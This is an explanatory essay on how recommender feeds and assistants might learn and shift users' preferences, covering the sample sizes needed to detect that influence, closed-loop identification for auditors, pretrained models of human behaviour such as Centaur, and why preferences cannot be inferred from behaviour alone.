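Under biased assimilation, a user shown woodworking clips develops a strong and lasting taste for woodworking. Under satiation, the user gets bored and then regains interest. Under hedonic adaptation, the user returns to normal, as they would have without the clips.

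With these settings, the satiation and hedonic adaptation models give exactly the same ratings after each of the 20 clips. Adding more clips would not make their ratings differ, but adding a break does.

With γ = 0.1, mere exposure raises the rating from 0.30 to 0.91, about the same as under biased assimilation. But if the user starts at −0.3, mere exposure raises the rating to 0.84, while biased assimilation lowers it to −0.90.

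### Evidence from people

Curmei and colleagues cite a review of 200 studies of mere exposure, though many experiments used stimuli that meant nothing to the subjects, such as Japanese characters shown to people who could not read them. In an experiment more like a feed, people saw pictures of made-up products, and each extra exposure raised their rating of the product's proportions by 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the shape was, the gain fell to 0.03 points.

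As evidence for hedonic adaptation, Curmei and colleagues cite studies in which reported happiness fell 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into a song, and about 12 points over three 15-second viewings of paintings. Satiation would also produce these declines. As the table shows, an experimenter who measures a decline during exposure must also check for recovery to tell the two apart. The evidence for operant conditioning comes largely from animal experiments, with some from work on shoppers, and Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that extending it from behaviour to preferences is an assumption. They did not fit any of their three equations to data from users.

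Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, point to extensive empirical support for the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Rossi and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after discussion. But this evidence is about people influencing each other, and an article in a feed may not influence people the same way. The recommender versions of the model and Dean and Morgenstern's form of biased assimilation rest on mathematics and simulation.

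Several of the researchers who developed the satiation model later ran an experiment, reported in *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023). Paid online workers read 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rated each comic on a 9-point scale. A group of 40 saw the series in rotation, and a group of 38 saw the same comics one series at a time. If preferences were fixed, the order would not affect the ratings. Average ratings were higher in rotation for all five series, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them (0.29, 0.45 and 0.57 points).

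This apparent satiation showed up only among people who read comics less than daily. They rated every series higher in rotation, by 0.55 to 1.48 points. Daily readers rated every series higher in blocks, by 0.39 to 0.69 points. A satiation model with the same parameters for everyone would get the sign of the effect wrong for one of the groups.

These subgroup results are less reliable than they appear, because there were only 33 daily readers and the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. The intervals treat each rating as an independent observation, although every person gave ten ratings per series. In the block condition, each series also occupied a separate part of the half-hour session, so some of the difference may come from people tiring of the whole task. The experiment is decent evidence that ratings change, but much weaker evidence for any particular way they change.

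### What a wrong model costs

A platform that plans its feed with the wrong model can lose much of the rating it is trying to maximize. For example, a feed might have 20 slots to fill for a user who rates five unrelated topics at 0.3 each. If every topic follows the satiation settings from the table, 20 woodworking clips earn a total rating of 3.0, while rotating through the topics earns 5.7. If the user follows biased assimilation instead, 20 woodworking clips earn 12.1 and rotation earns 6.3. In either case, choosing a schedule based on the wrong model loses about half the possible total.

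An operator who tries to undo a shift in preferences could make it worse. Suppose a feed has turned a user against woodworking, and the operator responds by showing the user more woodworking clips. This works if the user averages their current preference with what they are shown, but if the user follows biased assimilation, each clip deepens the aversion.

An auditor's mistake can be harder to notice. An auditor who fits a hedonic adaptation model to a user's record assumes from the start that the feed has no effect, and a good fit will seem to confirm this. Standard performance measures may not reveal the problem. In simulations with mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues tested a recommender that showed only items lying in the direction the user was already moving. It beat an ordinary recommender on both average rating and variety because it kept changing the user's tastes.

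Lankireddy and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, an algorithm that wrongly assumes fixed preferences still ends up with correct estimates of a population's changing preferences.

A bad model is hard to detect early, which makes its consequences matter more. After the first woodworking clip, the three models in the table predict ratings of 0.33, 0.26 and 0.26. The toy model's measurement noise is 0.2, so one reading can hardly distinguish a growing taste for woodworking from boredom with it.

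## How many interactions does it take to learn a user's response?

In the toy model from the first section, the strongest woodworking clip moves a user's interest by 0.01, and the feed measures that interest with noise of 0.2. By the usual statistical standard, a test should give a false positive at most 5% of the time and detect a real effect at least 80% of the time. A test meets both requirements if the true effect is 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second).

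Suppose the feed tosses a coin at each step, shows either the most enticing clip or the most off-putting one, and compares the readings that come right after each kind. After N interactions the estimated push has a standard error of about 0.2/√N, so the feed needs

N = (2.8 × 0.2 / 0.01)² ≈ 3,140

Earlier clips also affect each reading. Treating their influence as extra noise raises the figure to about 3,330.

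This method uses only one of the fifty or so readings that each clip affects. If it is known that 98% of any departure from the user's ordinary level remains after each step, the feed can add up all past clips, with weights 1, 0.98, 0.98² and so on starting from the most recent, and compare the readings with that total. The total has a variance of about 25, compared with 1 for a single clip, so the feed needs about 1/25 as many interactions, or 124. For a user who starts at their ordinary level, the figure is nearer 149, because the total's variance takes time to build up.

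The feed needs even fewer interactions if it shows the strongest woodworking clip every time, so that all the pushes go the same way. If the user's ordinary level and the decay rate are both known, 23 interactions are enough. A plain average of the readings, which doesn't use the decay rate, would need only about 25.

| Design | Interactions | Feed, 50 clips an evening | Assistant, twice a day |
|---|---|---|---|
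| Random clips, next reading only | 3,140 | 63 evenings | 4.3 years |
| Random clips, decay rate known | 124 | 2.5 evenings | 2 months |
| One clip held, decay rate and ordinary level known | 23 | half an evening | 12 days |

These numbers are for detecting the push, which is much easier than measuring it precisely. When an effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero, its standard error is 36% of its size. With random clips, reducing that to 10% takes about 13 times as many interactions.

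### When interests wander by themselves

So far the user's interest has changed only in response to clips. Suppose it also moves at random, by about 0.02 per step, because of other things in the user's life. Then 23 strong clips raise the interest by 0.19, while the random movements over the same period typically shift it up or down by 0.08.

The margin is smaller than it looks, because the test with a held clip relies on averaging out noise over 23 readings, and drift doesn't average out. If the interest drifts upward at step 5, it is probably still high at step 20, so the readings all err in the same direction. A feed that ignores drift will falsely detect an effect about 22% of the time when the clips have none. A feed that accounts for drift has only about a 42% chance of detecting the real effect in 23 interactions, and needs about 45 to bring that chance back to 80%.

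A mistake about the user's ordinary level distorts the estimate similarly. If the true level is 0.1 higher than the value the feed uses, clips with no effect will appear to have a push of 0.0076, about three quarters of the real push. And if the user starts helping a friend in a workshop on the same evening, the feed can't separate the friend's influence from its own using a single run of identical clips.

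The remedy is to vary the input. If the feed shows 50 enticing clips and then 50 off-putting ones, an error in the assumed level affects both halves equally, and the drift is unlikely to reverse just when the clips do. One such cycle would detect the push more than 95% of the time, even if the ordinary level is unknown, provided the decay rate and the rough size of the drift are known. Showing several blocks in random order would also guard against outside events. Drift has little effect on the slow method at the top of the table, because the drift is unrelated to the last coin toss. That method needs about 4,120 interactions instead of about 3,330, and its false alarm rate stays at 5%.

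### Twenty topics instead of one

The best general result for preference dynamics with many topics comes from Sattar, Jedra and Dean (2024), in *Learning Linear Dynamics from Bilinear Observations*, who study

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

y(t) = u(t)ᵀ C x(t) + noise

Here u lists the p features of the recommended item, x lists the user's hidden interests, and A, B and C are unknown matrices. The first line is the toy model with many interests that can affect one another. In the second line, the rating depends on the item's features multiplied by the user's interests, which is what *bilinear* means. For example, ratings show how much a user likes woodworking only when the feed includes woodworking.

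Sattar and colleagues estimate the *Markov parameters* instead of estimating A, B and C directly. These are the matrices CB, CAB, CA²B and so on, which describe how an input affects outputs one, two, three or more steps later. In the toy model they are the numbers 0.01, 0.0098, 0.0096 and so on. With p topics, each one is a p-by-p table. The entry for woodworking and cooking in the third table is the effect of a cooking clip three steps ago on the rating of a woodworking clip now. If the feed keeps track of the last L steps, it has p²L unknowns to estimate.

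The rating is a sum of these unknowns, each multiplied by a product of known inputs, so the feed can estimate them all by ordinary least squares. The inputs have to vary enough to tell the unknowns apart, a condition called *persistent excitation*. A feed that always shows a cooking clip just before a woodworking clip cannot separate the effect of the cooking clip from the user's underlying taste for woodworking. A feed that shows a user only five of 20 topics gets data on only 25 of the 400 topic pairs. Sattar and colleagues prove that if the feed chooses its inputs independently at random, with high probability the data contain information about every combination of the unknowns, and that information grows in proportion to the number of interactions T. The estimation error then shrinks as 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many interactions.

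In their simulations with p = 3, the error rose to a peak before declining smoothly. The peak came at T = 300 with L = 30 and at T = 500 with L = 50. This is the point T = L + p²L, where the feed has as many usable readings as unknowns. Least squares can then fit every reading perfectly, including the noise, and its estimates are most erratic. A method that penalizes large estimates would reduce the peak, so the peak is partly a product of using least squares. But below that value of T, no method can determine all of the unknowns from the readings alone.

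With 20 topics and a memory of 10 steps, there are 20² × 10 = 4,000 unknowns. At 50 interactions a day, the feed needs 80 days to collect as many readings as unknowns. The error peaks at that point, so learning the user's response takes longer than 80 days. A memory of 10 steps is also short. In the toy model, 82% of a push remains after 10 steps, and the feed would have to track about 150 steps to capture 95% of the total effect. That would raise the number of unknowns to 60,000, and collecting that many readings would take more than three years.

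The learning speed that the theorems guarantee is slower still. The 2024 proof requires considerably more than p²L interactions. *Explore-then-Commit for Nonstationary Linear Bandits with Latent Dynamics* (Choi, Sattar and colleagues, 2025) reduced the requirement to roughly p²L(L + 1) times a logarithm. For a memory of 10 steps, the factor of L + 1 alone increases 80 days to about two and a half years. Nobody has shown that the extra factor is necessary, and it may only reflect the method of proof.

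A feed can use what it has learned while it is still learning. The algorithm of Choi and colleagues shows random items for about T^(2/3) of T planned interactions, then commits to the sequence with the best estimated payoff. Its total shortfall from the best fixed sequence also grows as T^(2/3). Hwang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Block Optimism for Nonstationary Bandits with Latent Linear Dynamics*, removed the long random phase. Their algorithm plans a short block of items at a time, picks the block whose payoff could plausibly be highest given the data so far, and updates its estimates after each block. Uncertainty raises a block's score under this rule, so the algorithm tries uncertain blocks. The shortfall grows only as √T. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, which the theory doesn't specify, that is 100 units instead of 464 over 10,000 interactions. Both algorithms can plan with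 the Markov parameters alone, without recovering the user's interests on their own scale.

### When the effect of a clip depends on the user

In all of these results a clip pushes every user state by the same amount. Under biased assimilation, which the previous section described, the same clip attracts somebody who likes woodworking and repels somebody who doesn't. A natural way to allow for this is to let inputs multiply the state in the first equation too:

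x(t+1) = (A₀ + u₁(t) A₁ + … + u_p(t) A_p) x(t) + B u(t) + noise

*Finite Sample Identification of Partially Observed Bilinear Dynamical Systems* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case with the state hidden. In the simpler model, ten past clips have ten separate effects, which add up. Here each clip changes how the effects of earlier clips carry forward, so the method has to learn an effect for every combination of past clips. The number of unknowns for each output becomes (p+1)^L + p − 1. With p = 2 and L = 7 that is 2,188, and the simulated error peaked near that value, as expected, at T = 2,195.

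With 20 topics and a memory of 10 steps, the number is about 17 trillion, and a user watching 50 clips a day would take about 900 million years to supply that many readings. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026) improved the error bound, so that reaching a given accuracy takes roughly the square root of the data the 2025 bound requires, but the amount still grows exponentially with memory. The 2025 paper suggests that carefully designed inputs could avoid the exponential growth, but this remains a conjecture.

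The problem is so hard because the user's state is hidden. *Finite Sample Identification of Bilinear Dynamical Systems* (Sattar, Oymak and Ozay, 2022) shows that when the whole state is observed at every step, learning the response requires only about n(p+1) interactions, where n is the number of interests and p is the number of topics. For 20 interests and 20 topics, that is 420 interactions, or a little over eight days. No feed measures all 20 interests directly after every clip, but better measurements would bring a feed somewhat closer to this case.

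In practice, an engineer would assume the form of the equation for a user's response rather than fit 17 trillion free parameters. Dean and Morgenstern's biased-assimilation rule, for example, has a single unknown response parameter, η. Assuming the form makes learning much faster, but the assumed form may be wrong.

### Borrowing from other users

The counts above assume the platform starts with no information about each user, but a platform with a million users can pool their data. If each of them watches 50 clips a day, the platform collects 50 million readings a day, or 12,500 for each of the 4,000 unknowns. Spread evenly over the day, the 3,330 readings that the slowest method needs to detect the toy push would arrive in about six seconds. If the platform randomizes only 1% of its clips, collecting them would take about ten minutes.

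This identifies the average response. What is left to learn is how each person deviates from it. Suppose the push averages 0.01 across users, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Before a new user has watched anything, the platform can guess 0.01 and will typically be wrong by 0.003, or 30% of the push. To do as well from that user's own data alone, with random clips and a known decay rate, would take about 176 interactions. So the population is worth 176 interactions with the person, and the best estimate after N interactions is the weighted average

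(N × the person's own estimate + 176 × the population average) / (N + 176)

Statisticians call this a *hierarchical* model: it treats each person's parameters as draws from a population whose average and spread the platform also estimates.

Pooling helps less with learning how a person differs from others. To distinguish a push of 0.013 from one of 0.010, the platform has to detect a difference of 0.003. That takes about 11 times as many interactions as detecting a push of 0.010, or roughly 1,380 interactions over 28 evenings. Pooling can also produce an average that fits no one. For example, combining the occasional and daily comics readers from the previous section would partly cancel out their apparently opposite responses to variety.

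Platforms can learn a user's preferences from even fewer interactions if people differ in only a few ways. *Optimal Sequential Recommendations* (2025) assumes that users and items each fall into a limited number of types, so a small table of user types and item types captures everyone's preferences. With 100 equally common user types, seven yes-or-no answers could in principle be enough to identify a new user's type, since 2⁷ is 128. If each answer is wrong 30% of the time, the minimum rises to about 56. The paper also assumes that the table's entries are independent of one another, which it acknowledges is a strong assumption.

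Types are a crude description, and many systems instead use a short list of numbers for each person. In a simulation in *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), the learner fits a rank-10 model to 100,000 choices between pairs of options, using one representation shared by all users and a small set of weights for each user. Ten numbers are far quicker to learn than 4,000. But both papers concern what people like, not how their likes change. It seems plausible that responses also vary along a few dimensions, but that is a separate empirical claim.

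The dynamics can also have a simple structure. If a user's preferences across 20 topics depend on five hidden interests, 200 numbers determine the whole series of Markov parameters, however long the memory is. Most of the 60,000 unknowns in the earlier example would then be redundant.

### Pretrained models of human behaviour

A platform could also start from a model trained on people in general. The best-known attempt is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues built from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They transcribed 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices, into plain English and trained the model to predict each choice from the instructions and everything the participant had done so far.

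The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama without the extra training and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. (These are geometric averages, converted from the paper's negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.56.) Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

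| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task, new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New task with three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain: logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The last row is less impressive than the others. The reasoning items came from the Law School Admission Test, and if they had that test's usual five answer choices, random guessing would score 20%.

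Critics have mostly attacked the idea that Centaur models the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it proposes no mechanisms of cognition and is at most on the way to a unified model of behaviour. According to Science (2025), sceptical researchers pointed out that it reacts faster and recalls far more digits than people can. In a simulated task where some people plan two steps ahead and others repeat whatever was rewarded last time, Centaur produced about the same mix of planners and repeaters as human participants did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for planning the first step.

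In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and removed information that a person would need. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur's predictions of people's choices got worse, but were still better than those of the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When they deleted everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur's predictions were still better on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate answers.

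This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of cognition. But it also suggests that a system can learn to predict somebody quickly, since a record of past choices alone carried a lot of information about the next one.

For steering, a more important distinction is between predicting a person's next choice from their true history and generating a whole course of behaviour under inputs that nobody has tried. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) evaluates Centaur on both and concludes that it is not yet a good stand-in for human participants. Binz and colleagues got good results when they used Centaur to generate whole courses of behaviour, but they tested only three tasks, which is a small sample. On one task, Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8.

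Like the pilots, Centaur's participants were mostly pursuing goals that an experimenter had set, such as winning points, so we can learn little from their choices about how people's wants change. Whalen, in *Groundbreaking new AI trained on psychology studies can predict human behavior*, reports that the participants were also mainly educated people from industrialized Western countries, and that the researchers plan to quadruple the data and broaden it. If a platform starts with a prior from the wrong population, the resulting error shrinks slowly. In the toy example, if the average for a new user's community is 0.005 away from the average the platform assumes, half of that error remains after 176 interactions.

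### Old data expire

Under the 1/√T rule, the error eventually becomes as small as anyone likes, provided the response itself stays the same. In the drift discussed earlier, the user's interest changed, but the rule for how clips change that interest was fixed. The theorem by Hwang and colleagues and the others above rely on the same assumption. Real people's responses can change too, as they become more or less impressionable, take up hobbies, have children and learn how the feed works.

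Suppose the push does a random walk, changing by a typical amount s at each interaction, and the feed estimates its current value from the last W interactions. The noise in the readings contributes σ²/W to the squared error, where σ is the noise in one reading. But a reading from k interactions ago reflects a push that has since moved by about s√k, and averaging these outdated values over the window contributes about s²W/3. The total is

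squared error ≈ σ²/W + s²W/3

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The squared error is smallest when the two terms are equal, at W = √3 σ/s, where it is 2σs/√3. More data from that person cannot reduce it further.

For example, suppose σ = 0.2 and the push changes by about 0.001, a tenth of its size, over 1,000 interactions.

| Window (interactions) | Typical error, as a share of the push |
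|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% |
| 11,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 58% |

With the simple method, the best window is about 11,000 interactions (220 evenings of 50 clips), and the feed's estimate is still typically off by more than a quarter. If the decay rate is known and the feed can use each clip's lasting effect, the best window shrinks to about 2,200 interactions and the error to 12%. If the push changes three times as fast, the best window for the simple method is about 3,650 interactions. The full model, with 20 topics and 10 steps of memory, needs 4,010, so one person's data would go out of date before there was enough of it to fit that model.

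Good predictions don't guarantee that a system's estimate of a person's preferences follows those preferences as they change. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that summarizes product reviews for individual readers, and gives a mathematical bound on how much greater the system's losses can be than if it knew each reader's changing preferences. *PREFER* notes that this bound doesn't establish how closely the estimates follow the preferences themselves, and checks this separately by comparing learned and true trajectories.

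Pooling gets around part of the problem, because a platform can re-estimate the average response every day from fresh data, but it can't do this for an individual's deviation from that average. The problem is worse for systems that people use less often, since how much people change depends on the time that passes, not the number of interactions. If the push changes by 0.001 over 20 days, a feed gets 1,000 readings from a user in that time, while an assistant consulted twice a day gets 40. If the readings were equally noisy, the assistant's estimate would be most accurate with a three-year window, and its typical error would still be 60% of the push. However, a conversation may well carry more information than a click.

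## What can a system learn by watching, and what stays hidden unless it intervenes?

Most of the sample sizes in the previous section assume that the feed picks clips at random or on a schedule. A real feed picks them based on what the user just did, and in that case even unlimited data may not reveal how the clips affect the user.

Suppose the toy feed could measure the user's interest exactly and always showed a clip of matching strength, so that u(t) = x(t). Outside events also move the interest a little at each step. Putting the feed's rule into the user's rule gives

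x(t+1) = 0.98 x(t) + 0.01 x(t) + outside events = 0.99 x(t) + outside events

The log reveals the 0.99, but not how it divides into memory and push. All the users in this table would leave the same kind of log:

| Memory | Push | Time constant while the feed matches the user's interest | Time constant if the feed switches to unrelated clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 100 interactions | 100 interactions |
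| 0.98 | 0.01 | 100 interactions | 50 interactions |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 100 interactions | 20 interactions |

The clips have no effect on the interest of the user in the top row, but the user in the bottom row would lose interest five times faster without them. Engineers call this the problem of *closed-loop identification*. In statistical terms, the user's current interest is a confounder, because it determines both the next clip and the next level of interest. Anyone who estimates preference shifts from past logs, as Carroll and colleagues do, has to deal with this problem.

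A platform can avoid the problem by choosing some clips at random, but regulators and academics usually can't run experiments on platforms they don't run, and some experiments would be unethical. Cheng and colleagues therefore ask under what conditions an outsider could learn the platform's influence from logs alone.

### Using outside shocks

Their model has one equation for the user and one for the platform:

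x(t) = f(x(t−1)) + g(u(t−1)) + ξ(t)

u(t) = h(x(t)) + r(u(t−1))

Here x is what the user consumes, u is what the platform recommends, and ξ is a shock from outside, such as a news event. The function h describes how the platform reacts to consumption, and r describes how much it carries over from its own last recommendations. In symbols, the *steerability of consumption* from the first section is

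S(u, u′) = E[x(t) | do(u(t−1) := u′)] − E[x(t) | do(u(t−1) := u)]

where "do" means that someone sets the recommendation regardless of what the user did before. In this model S(u, u′) equals g(u′) − g(u), so the task is to learn g.

An auditor could isolate the effect of recommendations by comparing users who watched the same amount but received different recommendations. But a platform running a fixed algorithm gives the same recommendations to users with the same history. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks at two successive time steps can make such comparisons possible.

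For example, suppose a user's weekly hours of woodworking videos equal half of last week's hours, plus a quarter of an hour for each of last week's recommendations, plus any outside shock. The platform makes one recommendation for each hour watched this week, plus half as many as it made last week. Two users start with no viewing and no recommendations. A visit to a friend's workshop adds four hours to user A's viewing in week 1, and a broken chair adds three hours to user B's in week 2.

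| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1: hours watched | 4 | 0 |
| Week 1: recommendations | 4 | 0 |
| Week 2: hours watched | 3 | 3 |
| Week 2: recommendations | 5 | 3 |
| Week 3: hours watched | 2.75 | 2.25 |

In week 2, both users watch three hours, but A gets two more recommendations because the platform's recommendations still depend on week 1. In week 3, A watches half an hour more than the other user. Each extra recommendation therefore adds a quarter of an hour, which is the right answer. Real users would have further shocks in week 3, but these would average out over many users.

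If the only shock came in week 2, everyone would enter that week with the same past, so everybody who watched three hours would get exactly three recommendations. The auditor would have nobody to compare them with. More generally, Cheng and colleagues prove that with fewer than two shocks, there is always some set of starting conditions under which the data can't determine the steerability.

The platform also has to be *responsive*, which roughly means that a shock to consumption can move its carried-over recommendations to any level. A platform whose recommendations depend only on current consumption, like the toy feed at the start of this section, fails this condition however many shocks there are.

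One shock can be enough if all the relationships are linear and the auditor sees a longer record. User A's record alone then gives the answer. If a is the share of viewing that persists and b is the effect of a recommendation, A's viewing in weeks 2 and 3 gives

4a + 4b = 3

3a + 5b = 2.75

and the solution is a = 0.5, b = 0.25. The linear assumption does a lot of work here, because it lets the auditor assume that the fifth recommendation has the same effect as the first.

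The result also requires that the shocks behind the comparison be unrelated to later shocks. Suppose user A's viewing in week 1 came from a class that meets every two weeks, and the class adds another half hour in week 3. The auditor would see a one-hour difference between A and B and conclude that recommendations are twice as powerful as they are. Trends that last for weeks would cause the same error, and they seem common on video platforms.

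The model also assumes that only the last step matters. Cheng and colleagues tested how useful this assumption is on American avocado sales, with price as the action and demand as the consumption. When they adjusted only for the latest demand figure, every level of past demand occurred with both high and low prices. When they adjusted for the last nine figures, 73 of the 145 patterns of past demand never occurred with a high price, so high and low prices couldn't be compared for those patterns. This shows why a short memory is convenient, but not that the assumption is true, because their check for bias compares estimates only with others that use the same length of history.

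### States that leave no trace

The steerability of consumption concerns behaviour, which the platform can measure, but a user's inner state is harder to recover. In the first section's example, the platform could not tell from a log how far an interest had moved on its own scale. With several interests, the ambiguity is worse because a fitted model can also mix them. A model with axes for woodworking and cooking makes the same predictions as one with axes for their sum and their difference, if its other numbers change to match. Control engineers say that data determine a state-space model only up to a change of coordinates.

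A system can choose effective actions without recovering hidden features exactly. In *Identifiable Latent Bandits*, Balcıoğlu, Mwai and colleagues (2024) study a doctor who chooses among treatments for a chronic disease. The best treatment depends on hidden features of the patient, which an algorithm tries to learn from the records of earlier patients. The researchers prove that, under their assumptions, the algorithm can recover only a version of those features that may be stretched, shifted and mixed together, but that this is enough to predict how well each treatment works. For example, suppose the benefit of a treatment is the hidden feature times a weight. If the algorithm's version of the feature is twice too large, it will learn a weight that is half as large, so the predicted benefit will still be right. The proof assumes that the hidden features stay constant, which is a better fit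 for a slowly progressing disease than for changing preferences.

A change of coordinates does matter to someone who wants to protect a particular part of the user's state. An engineer can't use a fitted model to protect the user's trust until somebody establishes which combination of the model's axes represents trust.

Some parts of the state may not affect the measurements at all. Suppose woodworking clips also make the user dissatisfied with the tools they own, but this never affects how long they watch:

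interest: x(t+1) = 0.98 x(t) + 0.01 u(t)

dissatisfaction: z(t+1) = 0.98 z(t) + 0.02 u(t)

measurement: y(t) = x(t) + noise

Fifty of the strongest clips raise the interest to 0.32 and the dissatisfaction to 0.64. If the 0.02 were zero or negative, the log would look the same. Varying the clips wouldn't reveal the difference, because no clip makes dissatisfaction show up in watch time. Engineers call this an *unobservable direction*. The feed can move the user a long way in it without anyone being able to tell from the feed's data. A survey question about tools would make the change visible. Periods when the user is away are also hard to study. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (Zhang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are no data to check a model of what happens to a person between actions against.

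### Preferences or mistakes?

Now suppose that an observer knew what a person would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even this would not reveal what the person wants. They describe a person with a *reward function*, which represents the person's wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's rationality and biases. Many combinations produce the same behaviour. For example, the owner of the smart pantry from the first section might eat Doritos whenever they are in the house for any of these reasons:

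| What the owner wants | How the owner chooses |
|---|---|
| To eat Doritos | Picks whatever they want most |
| To eat healthily | Gives in to temptation |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| To avoid Doritos | Always picks whatever they want least |

The proof is very short. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that ignores it and simply produces the observed behaviour.

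When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails for explanations of a person's behaviour. Any full explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. Saying that the person follows a fixed habit, or loves whatever they happen to do, adds hardly anything to that, so these explanations are about as short as possible. An explanation that most people would find reasonable is longer because it also has to describe the person's biases in detail, such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

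The weakest part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is the claim that reasonable explanations are longer, which they present as a conjecture. A complicated explanation can still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, just as complicated laws of physics may be the shortest account of what physicists observe. But another part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the wants and the planner turns "wants Doritos and picks what they want most" into "wants to avoid Doritos and picks what they want least". Both explanations produce the same behaviour and are almost equally short, so simplicity gives very little reason to think the owner likes Doritos rather than hates them.

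People can judge what others want. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about wants and rationality that don't come from observation alone, and they recommend giving machines similar assumptions. The main replies to the problem supply such assumptions in different ways.

Economists commonly assume that people choose what is best for them, apart from random errors. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an observer who makes this kind of assumption can determine a person's rewards, up to a constant, by watching the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences. Some ambiguity can still remain. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) notes that choices between two options reveal only the ratio of the reward to the noise in the person's decisions, so an observer may be unable to distinguish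 someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from someone who cares little but chooses carefully.

Other economists build a particular kind of irrationality into the model. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models a person with two modes of thinking and shows that, under this model, an analyst can recover the person's preferences from their choices in menus of two and three options. To rank two options, the analyst looks at how the odds of choosing one over the other change when a third is added. A feed could easily collect such data, but the ranking may be wrong if the model doesn't accurately describe how the person chooses.

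Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn people's biases from data. They assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want also plans consistently. So the researchers also assume either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, the observer can learn the person's biases from those tasks and use them to infer what the person wants in the others.

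They tested both versions on simulated agents that moved around a grid of good and bad locations. Some agents were short-sighted, some were overconfident or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. Learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But it required a neural network that imitates planning, and the network's errors hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. This is a limitation of the 2019 planner, so a better network might reverse the result. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites Chan and colleagues' finding that modelling systematic irrationality can work better than assuming people are perfectly rational. The known-goals assumption seems the most useful for assistants, because users often state a goal, such as finding a dinner recipe that takes under half an hour.

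*Learning human preferences*, an essay inspired by system identification, suggests assuming that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This is often sensible, but an auditor who assumed it could never find that a feed had changed someone's preferences quickly, because they would classify any rapid change as a change of belief.

### A biased user who looks unbiased

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem persists even when the observer knows what the user wants. Its simulated user repeatedly chooses among options that either succeed or fail, and wants them to succeed. The user keeps a range of guesses about how often each option succeeds, draws one guess per option at random, and picks the option with the highest draw. This method is called *Thompson sampling*. The observer sees which options the user picks, but not whether they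 succeed.

A user with a *static bias* misperceives results at a constant rate. The user sees a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. (In this example, u is a probability and not an input.) An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

ν = u μ + v (1 − μ)

Suppose u = 0.9 and v = 0.3, and the two options succeed 80% and 50% of the time. They seem to succeed with probabilities

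0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

Now suppose an unbiased user has options that really do succeed 78% and 60% of the time. If both users start with the same beliefs, they are equally likely to choose the first option, and then equally likely to see a success. Their beliefs therefore change in the same way, and the same reasoning applies to every later choice. Biechy and colleagues use this argument to prove that any sequence of choices is equally probable for both users, however long the observer watches, so no method that uses only the choices can identify the biased user better than chance.

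In this example, the bias makes the options look more alike, but the better one still looks better. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the worse option seems to succeed 55% of the time and the better one 40%, so the user comes to favour the worse one. An observer could not distinguish this user from an unbiased one who has found the better option.

Biechy and colleagues confirmed this in simulation. Two standard classifiers and an approximation of the best possible decision rule identified the biased user 50% of the time, to within 0.3 percentage points. The team also gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, 400 sequences from each type of user, with 25 to 400 choices per sequence. Its accuracy stayed between 48.8% and 50.7%. We learn little about language models from this test, though, because the theorem guarantees that a far more capable model would also be guessing.

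The theorem depends on the observer not knowing how often the options really succeed. An observer who knew that the options succeed 80% and 50% of the time could rule out the unbiased user who faces 78% and 60%. In the simulations, an observer who saw the results as well as the choices gradually worked out which user was biased. A platform may see some results, such as whether a product was returned, but it rarely knows whether an evening of videos was good for the person who watched them.

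### Making an option fail on purpose

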